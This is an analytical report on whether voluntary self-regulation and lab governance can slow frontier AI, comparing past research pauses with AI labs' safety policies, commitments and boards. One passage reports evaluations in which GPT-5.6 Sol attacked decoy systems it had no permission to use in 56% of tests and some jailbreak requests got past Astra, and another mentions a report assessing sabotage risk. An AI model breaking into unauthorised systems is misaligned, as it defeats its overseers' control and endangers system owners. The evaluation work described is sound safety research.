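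The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued those rules in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice for the safest to airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. NIH still funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

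Scientists therefore managed the pause themselves, and government money supported the rules that followed. The pause was fairly easy to keep because it was short, a conference was due to review it, and a scientist who broke it could not have claimed credit without publishing evidence of the breach. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, and Boyer's company, Genentech, opened in 1976. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and researchers had lost little by waiting.

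In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers promised in a letter to *Science* and *Nature* to pause experiments on the transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu for 60 days. Two laboratories had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The researchers extended the pause to about a year, with no formal penalty for breaking it. In January 2013 they ended it for countries that had settled the conditions for such work, but said that researchers in the United States, or with American funding, should wait for the government's rules. The pause delayed further experiments but did not keep the original results secret, since both studies were published while it was in effect.

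The US government imposed the next pause itself. In October 2014 it stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing funding proposals replaced it. NIH exempted some projects, and the order did not bind laboratories abroad that used no American money.

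This pause lasted more than three times as long as the one on H5N1 and five times as long as the one on recombinant DNA. The comparison is rough, since the experiments and the dangers differed. But researchers had decided when to end the voluntary pauses, and this time they had to wait for the government. The government could prolong a pause by refusing to fund the research, even without a law against it.

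### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Andrew King, Lenox's co-author, later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from outside organisations, check compliance impartially, and have a forum for revising their rules. INPO's history suggests that it also helps to have few members, all of whom suffer when one fails. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions.

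The heads of the leading AI labs are far fewer than INPO's 26 chief executives. But those labs don't all answer to the same government, and a lab outside an agreement could overtake those inside it.

Customers will notice if a lab promises not to release a model and then sells it. But a lab could break a promise about training or internal deployment without anyone outside knowing, unless it lets in outside evaluators or someone on its staff speaks out. Responsible Care shows that a company's reports on itself are weak evidence in such cases.

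AI labs would share only some of the harm from a failure. A catastrophe would harm every lab, and a lesser accident might lead to regulation of them all. But a lesser accident might also drive customers to a competitor, which would then gain from the failure. Even if the harm were fully shared, labs might not cooperate. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that when a whole industry suffers from failing to regulate itself, companies are tempted to leave the effort to others. The nuclear insurer reduced this temptation by making each utility pay for its own bad grades.

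AI labs face a weaker threat of regulation than nuclear utilities did. A utility needs a federal licence to run a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut the reactor down. Many AI regulations had been proposed by the start of December 2026, but few labs had reason to fear that a federal agency would halt a training run.

In some ways, AI is more like offshore drilling than nuclear power. The oil spill commission warned that INPO would be hard to copy because oil companies used more varied technology, guarded trade secrets and worried about breaking competition law. AI labs face similar difficulties, and their technology changes faster. Nuclear utilities also had less to lose by helping one another because, as King and Lenox observe, government regulation had reduced the economic competition between them.

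### More money and faster research

A sceptic could reply that these comparisons are of little use because far more money is at stake in AI. Biologists in 1974 risked losing a discovery to another laboratory, whereas an AI lab that pauses could lose customers, investors and perhaps its place among the leading labs.

An industry can restrain itself even when large sums are at stake. Nuclear power was a huge industry, and plant owners accepted intrusive inspections because accidents and shutdowns were expensive. Restraint depends on whether a company makes more money by being careful or careless. Customers may pay for a more reliable AI model, so market pressure could improve some safety practices. They have less reason to pay a lab to delay its next model, which is the kind of restraint pacing requires.

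The objection therefore weakens the hopeful precedents more than the discouraging ones. If chemical companies would not cut pollution faster for their shared reputation, there is little reason to expect more of AI labs, which have more to gain from racing. Asilomar is also less reassuring, because most of the scientists who stopped work there had no company to protect.

A different reply is that AI can speed up its own development. A biologist who secretly kept working through the field's seven-month pause would have gained about seven months. An AI lab that did the same could gain more, because it could use each improved model to build the next one faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a lab that cheats for four months before its rival notices gains a lead worth two months of full-speed work. If AI doubled the cheating lab's speed during those months while the rival kept to the agreed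 pace, the lead would be worth six months. Labs would be more tempted to cheat, and their rivals would have less time to respond.

Inspections every two years would be far too slow for such a race, and so would an official response like the one at Peach Bottom, where the NRC issued its order more than two years after INPO's first reports. If AI development accelerates as Amodei fears, a government that starts gathering evidence only after a lab breaks a commitment could also act too late.

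## The labs' written safety policies and how far they were kept

Some frontier labs have adopted stopping rules, which are more definite than the chemical industry's codes. These clauses in their safety policies name a capability or risk at which the company will halt training or release until safeguards are in place. If a lab followed such a rule even when it hurt its business, that would be good evidence that self-regulation can slow AI. But the labs write their own rules and can change them, as several have done.

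### How a stopping rule works

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its own models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and described a more dangerous ASL-3. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people to make biological weapons, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested its ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The rule had four steps:

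1. Anthropic named the capability that would call for stronger safeguards.
2. It tested for that capability every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute quadrupled. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.
3. If a test set off the alarm, Anthropic checked whether the next level's safeguards were ready. It needed security against theft of the weights before it could go on training, and protection against misuse before anyone could use the model.
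4. If the safeguards were missing, it paused until it had them.

A model keeps improving between tests, so Anthropic needed a warning threshold below the point of danger. It aimed to set the threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Tests were due each time effective compute grew fourfold, so a model just below the threshold at one test would be just below four times the threshold at the next. Anthropic would therefore catch it before it became dangerous, provided that the tests measured the right thing.

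Company staff made the judgements at every step. Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. If it concluded that a test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. Its board had to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic had set up. In later versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model was below a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, had outside inspectors and a federal regulator that could shut a plant.

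A rule that stops development until safeguards are ready causes no delay if they are ready in time. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction. As its policy required, it treated the model as if it had, switched on the ASL-3 safeguards and released it. The rule had usefully given staff a deadline for building those safeguards, but it did not slow the model's development.

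Eight days before that release, Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet. Under the earlier text, the only insiders it did not have to guard against were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The version of 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had access to the weights or could request it. Anthropic said that models at this level did not warrant protection against such people. That may be right, but the company made this judgment just before it had to meet the standard.

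### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, calls this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

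Anthropic's 2023 policy gave very little weight to rivals' behaviour. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, so it wrote that in ordinary circumstances the fact that other companies' models pose dangers "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

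Anthropic's own review of the first year found small lapses, which it lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had endangered anyone, and it deserves credit for admitting them. In two of these cases, it responded by relaxing the rule. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had produced hurried work, and it replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts because nobody could measure the margin reliably.

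By May 2025 Anthropic had also widened the exception for rivals. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and this put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The main text still included the promise to pause training.

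Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ greatly in places, for example on AI that could help an expert team build a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it, which would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers about the threat. In its 2025 policy, it had expected a similar capability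 to require ASL-4.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
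- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The first commitment fairly closely reflects how long one lab can delay a capability in a race. Suppose Anthropic leads a careless rival by three months and needs six to finish its safeguards. Under the old pledge it would have waited all six, and under the new one it would wait about three. If the rival keeps its speed, the capability arrives three months late in both cases. Waiting the extra three months would have put Anthropic behind the rival without delaying the capability any further, unless its example led the rival or a government to act.

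The second commitment is the kind of conditional promise that can sustain restraint in an assurance game, where each lab prefers to be careful as long as the others are. But neither commitment applies when the race is close and at least one rival is careless. Models of racing predict the most danger in this situation, and many people had hoped the original pledge would cover it. Even a real lead might not trigger a delay, because labs rarely have clear evidence of their competitors' progress.

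### Reasons for the change, and objections

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to society depends on every developer. It argued that if one lab stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful labs could no longer do safety research on the best models. It added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

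A second reason was that the tests had become hard to interpret. On 10 February, two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a halt, because the policy required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the model's aims were safe. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would have required at least security against theft by foreign states. Anthropic removed that requirement before any of its models had officially reached the threshold. We therefore can't know whether the old rule would have led to a pause, and the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid one.

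thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view of what it would mean if Anthropic did not follow its own recommendations even while it was ahead: its experiment in governing itself would largely have failed.

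Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it adopted version 3.0 through the amendment procedure it had announced, so it did not secretly break a rule. But an outsider deciding in 2024 whether to trust the company needed to know what it would do once pausing became expensive, and a promise it could withdraw at that point gave less assurance than it appeared to. Amodei seems to accept the general lesson, writing in his November essay, quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

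Anthropic offered more openness in return. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, along with goals for its safety work, and it grades its progress on those goals publicly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work, and includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model in question. One goal was to find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early.

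Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restored some of the old language. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside review of a Risk Report. By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its commitments did not cover, but it did not promise to do so.

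In November, Anthropic activated part of its safety policy because of progress towards AI that can build AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. That would fit METR's finding the same month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, since the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy was a doubling. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run at about that time, though the policy did not clearly require this.

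### Other labs' rules, and their exceptions for rivals

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models graded medium or below, and continue developing only those graded high or below.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision kept the High and Critical levels and added a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

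Critics told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was loosening its standards under pressure, and objected that it had made testing for political disinformation optional. OpenAI could reply that holding back a model adds little safety if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Its conditions for lowering safeguards are also sensible, and the duty to announce any change would let others challenge it. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the last one, that its safeguards stay more protective than the other lab's, still allows a large drop. If a careless lab's safeguards rate 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8, OpenAI could cut its own to 3 and still meet that condition. Other labs with a similar clause could then follow, so the least careful lab would end up determining how careful the rest had to be.

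Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. The company said that if a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or take further steps to keep the model from reaching the level unprotected. In its February 2025 revision, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Anthropic made the same change a year later and received far more criticism, perhaps because it had made the firmest promise.

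Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, has the bluntest wording. The company would stop developing a model that reached its critical level and would not release one at the level below. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe, such as a biological attack with mass casualties. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, Meta's can hardly be unique. The definition therefore includes an exception for rivals' models, which Meta could use without announcing it.

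The framework xAI published in August 2025 relies on measuring how often a model misbehaves. Its criteria for release include the model answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and lying less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Filters can lower both rates without changing what the model can do, so these criteria can delay a release but give xAI no reason to stop training.

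### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply its rule in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical, whether or not the company planned to release it. The framework did not describe the safeguards for Critical models, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked them out.

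A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general aim. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, the first model to do so. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later.

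| What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the model is Critical | Called it possible on 7 August and confirmed it on 1 September |
| Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Paused some training for two weeks while other training continued |
| Protect a Critical model during development | Strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring |
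| Have adequate safeguards before release | Kept the strongest cyber tools for a small group of testers and released a restricted version from 3 September |

OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it kept its rule. By the time it officially rated Astra Critical, it had tightened its controls and considered them sufficient. But the company chose when to make the rating official. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger, its training during August needs a better justification. Whether it broke the rule depends on which models it was training and how capable they were.

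OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the July attack on Hugging Face as much prominence as the framework in explaining the pause. Astra had no part in that attack, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model Critical, so the framework's strictest rule did not apply to the models that caused the damage.

OpenAI also published test results in support of the release. Researchers gave Astra difficult tasks and watched whether it would break into systems it had no permission to use. Astra stayed within its task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests when run without its usual safeguards, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. OpenAI had given Sol a lower capability rating, High, but that rating measures how much harm a model could do rather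 than how likely it is to misbehave.

OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests and Sol refused 59%. That is a big improvement, but about one request in 12 still got through Astra's safeguards. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who keep trying.

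The restrictions had a commercial downside that a company thinking only of sales would not have accepted. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack and interrupt it, even when the work had nothing to do with security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Customers who used the model through their own software would see the task stop.

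Astra is probably the best evidence so far that a written policy can change what a lab does. OpenAI took 27 days to go from first warning to release, and spent part of that time strengthening protections it might otherwise have left weaker. The policy delayed and restricted a release and contributed to a short pause in training, though OpenAI could still use Astra internally under the new controls.

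### The promises to the White House

Labs have also made promises to governments, which outsiders can compare with what the labs later published. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included letting outsiders test their models, protecting the weights against theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting what their models could and could not do.

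Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what all 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

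A score of zero here means that a company published nothing that earned a point. The company may still have had excellent security and not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Scores on other commitments could be too high, because a company can describe a careful testing programme and then run it carelessly. The researchers had no way to inspect either the security or the testing. Their scores are most reliable where companies had promised to publish something, such as reports on a model's abilities and limits.

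A perfect score would be little evidence that a company had slowed its AI development, because none of the eight commitments required it to stop anything. A lab could test every model, guard its weights, publish full reports and still train the next model as fast as its chips allowed.

### The promises at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A few others signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

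On paper, this gave every signatory a stopping rule. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. Its 65 criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, still well short of the paper's standard for good risk management.

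Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specify the capability at which they would pause development. These were two of the most common gaps, and a stopping rule needs both. Without them, an outsider can't show that a lab has broken its Seoul promise, because the lab can always maintain that the risk is still tolerable. A company does not need accident statistics to name the point at which it would stop, but the low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, since methods from aviation assume a long record of accidents that frontier AI doesn't have.

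At the February 2025 deadline, xAI published only a draft safety policy, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six. Mistral still received an F for its safety framework in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline.

### Late and missing safety reports

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, which reports the tests it has run and the risks it has found. The promise to publish a card is the easiest to check, because customers, researchers and competitors can see at once whether the lab has done so.

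Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025. It published the model card about three weeks later, and the first version gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. Google said that the release was experimental and that full documentation would come when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The dispute was over whether making the experimental version public counted as a release. Millions of people could use that version, so any danger in the model was already present when Google opened it to them.

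OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The company had again applied its own definition to its own product, but its argument was stronger than Google's because it already sold more capable models.

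The longest of these delays was at xAI. The company released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, describing it as the world's most intelligent model, but did not publish a model card until 20 August, six weeks later. It kept the model on sale in the meantime, while safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Amodei's race to the top depends on this sort of pressure, which may have helped, since xAI did eventually publish the card.

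A lab that publishes its report late may still have run the tests before release and been slow to write them up. But outsiders couldn't examine the results when an objection might have changed the decision to release. A lab that treats its report as paperwork to finish after the launch is also unlikely to let the findings stop a launch.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest regular audit is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its Summer 2026 edition, from July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. An independent expert panel assigns grades on the US university scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Four of the columns below come from the index's summary. "Existential safety" is how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

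| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
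| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

Every company did better at sharing information than at preparing for very capable AI. This is roughly what one would expect from voluntary commitments, because a lab gives up much less by publishing a report than by holding back a model. The gap is widest at Anthropic, which earned a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety.

Most companies did not improve on their grades in the Winter 2025 index, which covered eight companies (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). Meta rose from D to D+, but OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D−, and both xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. The reviewers also found that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from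 safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and its president, Max Tegmark, has condemned Anthropic by name. The panel's independence reduces the risk of bias, but the institute still decides what the index measures. The grades also depend on how experts weigh very different things, so the difference between a C and a C+ means little. The withdrawn pledges are firmer evidence, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

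Audits of this kind can also reward labs for promising less. If auditors scored only compliance, a lab could raise its score by replacing a promise to stop with a promise to "strongly consider" stopping, which it could keep while carrying on. The index partly avoids this by grading the content of each framework, but Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework five months after withdrawing the firmest pledge in the industry.

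Thezvi also argues that a company could probably meet the requirement for risk reports in form but not in substance. He points out that Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with California's disclosure law, alongside the policy that it says guides its decisions. An auditor can read both documents, but to find out whether a lab kept training when its own policy required it to stop, they would need the lab's computing records and test results, and someone inside willing to explain them.

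## Boards, investors and staff inside the labs

Directors and employees can see computing records and test results that outside auditors lack, and some can act on what they see. A slowdown requires executives, directors, shareholders and staff to at least tolerate it, because an order to stop has little effect if the company can remove whoever gave it.

A lab's governance structure fails when a body that has a power on paper cannot use it, or loses it by trying to. A lab that carries on at full speed has not necessarily failed in this way. The people in charge may have looked at the evidence and thought it safe enough to continue, even if others think the danger is greater.

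### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, made an unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that cared about safety and shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This rule would take one lab out of the race near the end, when racing is probably most dangerous. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. It still competes with Anthropic, so either it thinks Anthropic fails one of these tests or it no longer feels bound by the promise.

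In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. The directors owed their duty to the mission, which gave them more legal freedom to put caution ahead of revenue than almost all other boards have had. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

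On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Three days later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many had a financial reason to want him back, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for his return. By the end of 21 November the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

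There is little evidence that OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman to slow AI down, although people sometimes describe it that way. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dispute was partly about whether the board could oversee safety, but not about stopping a particular model.

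Whether or not Altman deserved dismissal, the structure failed. The board had the legal power to remove him and used it, but could not sustain its decision for a week because its authority depended on staff who could leave and on a partner rich enough to employ them all.

A board that ordered a six-month halt in training might do better than OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, if it explained its reasons. OpenAI's staff heard almost nothing to justify the dismissal, whereas employees who had seen alarming test results might support a halt. They would still have shares at stake, though, and another company could still offer them jobs.

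### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new superalignment team. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who later dismissed Altman. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, people close to the team told Fortune magazine that it had never received the promised fifth.

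Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share of computing power it covered would have shrunk each year, because the company had promised only a fifth of what it had in July 2023. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the labs in his model, the same amount would have been 5% of the total a year later.

No one outside OpenAI's management could make the company keep its promise. The team's leaders could complain or leave, and once they left, no one was left inside to defend the promise.

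### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft owned about 27%, and staff and other investors owned the rest.

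The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

These powers have firmer support than the board had in 2023, because two state officials can hold OpenAI to the terms. But the powers expressly provide only for halting a release, which need not slow training or internal deployment. The Foundation may also be reluctant to overrule the company, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

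The terms may not be permanent either. OpenAI has been preparing to go public, and one critic of its structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure lowered its share price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, tried to block the restructuring in court, claiming that the company had betrayed its charitable mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while his case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later, before any trial. Musk also owned a competing lab, which made his lawsuit an awkward way to protect a charity's purpose, though it didn't make his legal argument wrong.

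### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

DeepMind's founders sold their lab to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for more legal independence. They wanted a structure, possibly like a nonprofit's, that would keep a single company from controlling very powerful AI. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without granting that independence.

Google owned the lab and was entitled to refuse, so although one may object to the decision, it wasn't a failure of governance. If the founders made a mistake, it was in their timing, because they had much more bargaining power before the sale than after it, when they depended on Google for money and computing power. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders wrote their rules before they took most of their investors' money.

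### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety, and they tried a different arrangement. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special share that has no claim on profits but lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust's power would grow until it could elect a majority of the board. Trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

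The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they wanted a slowdown that he opposed, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. The directors would then have to overrule him or replace him. This could take weeks, and a training run might finish in that time.

The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes the seven-seat board as it stood in early October. The trust could fill four seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and holders of preferred stock had elected one. But one of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, which left three directors on each side. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had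 a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

The trust's independence depends on its trustees as well as its rules. One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If trustees can expect to move into senior posts at the company, they have a reason not to quarrel with it, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee.

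By late October the remaining four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them whether a training run was dangerous.

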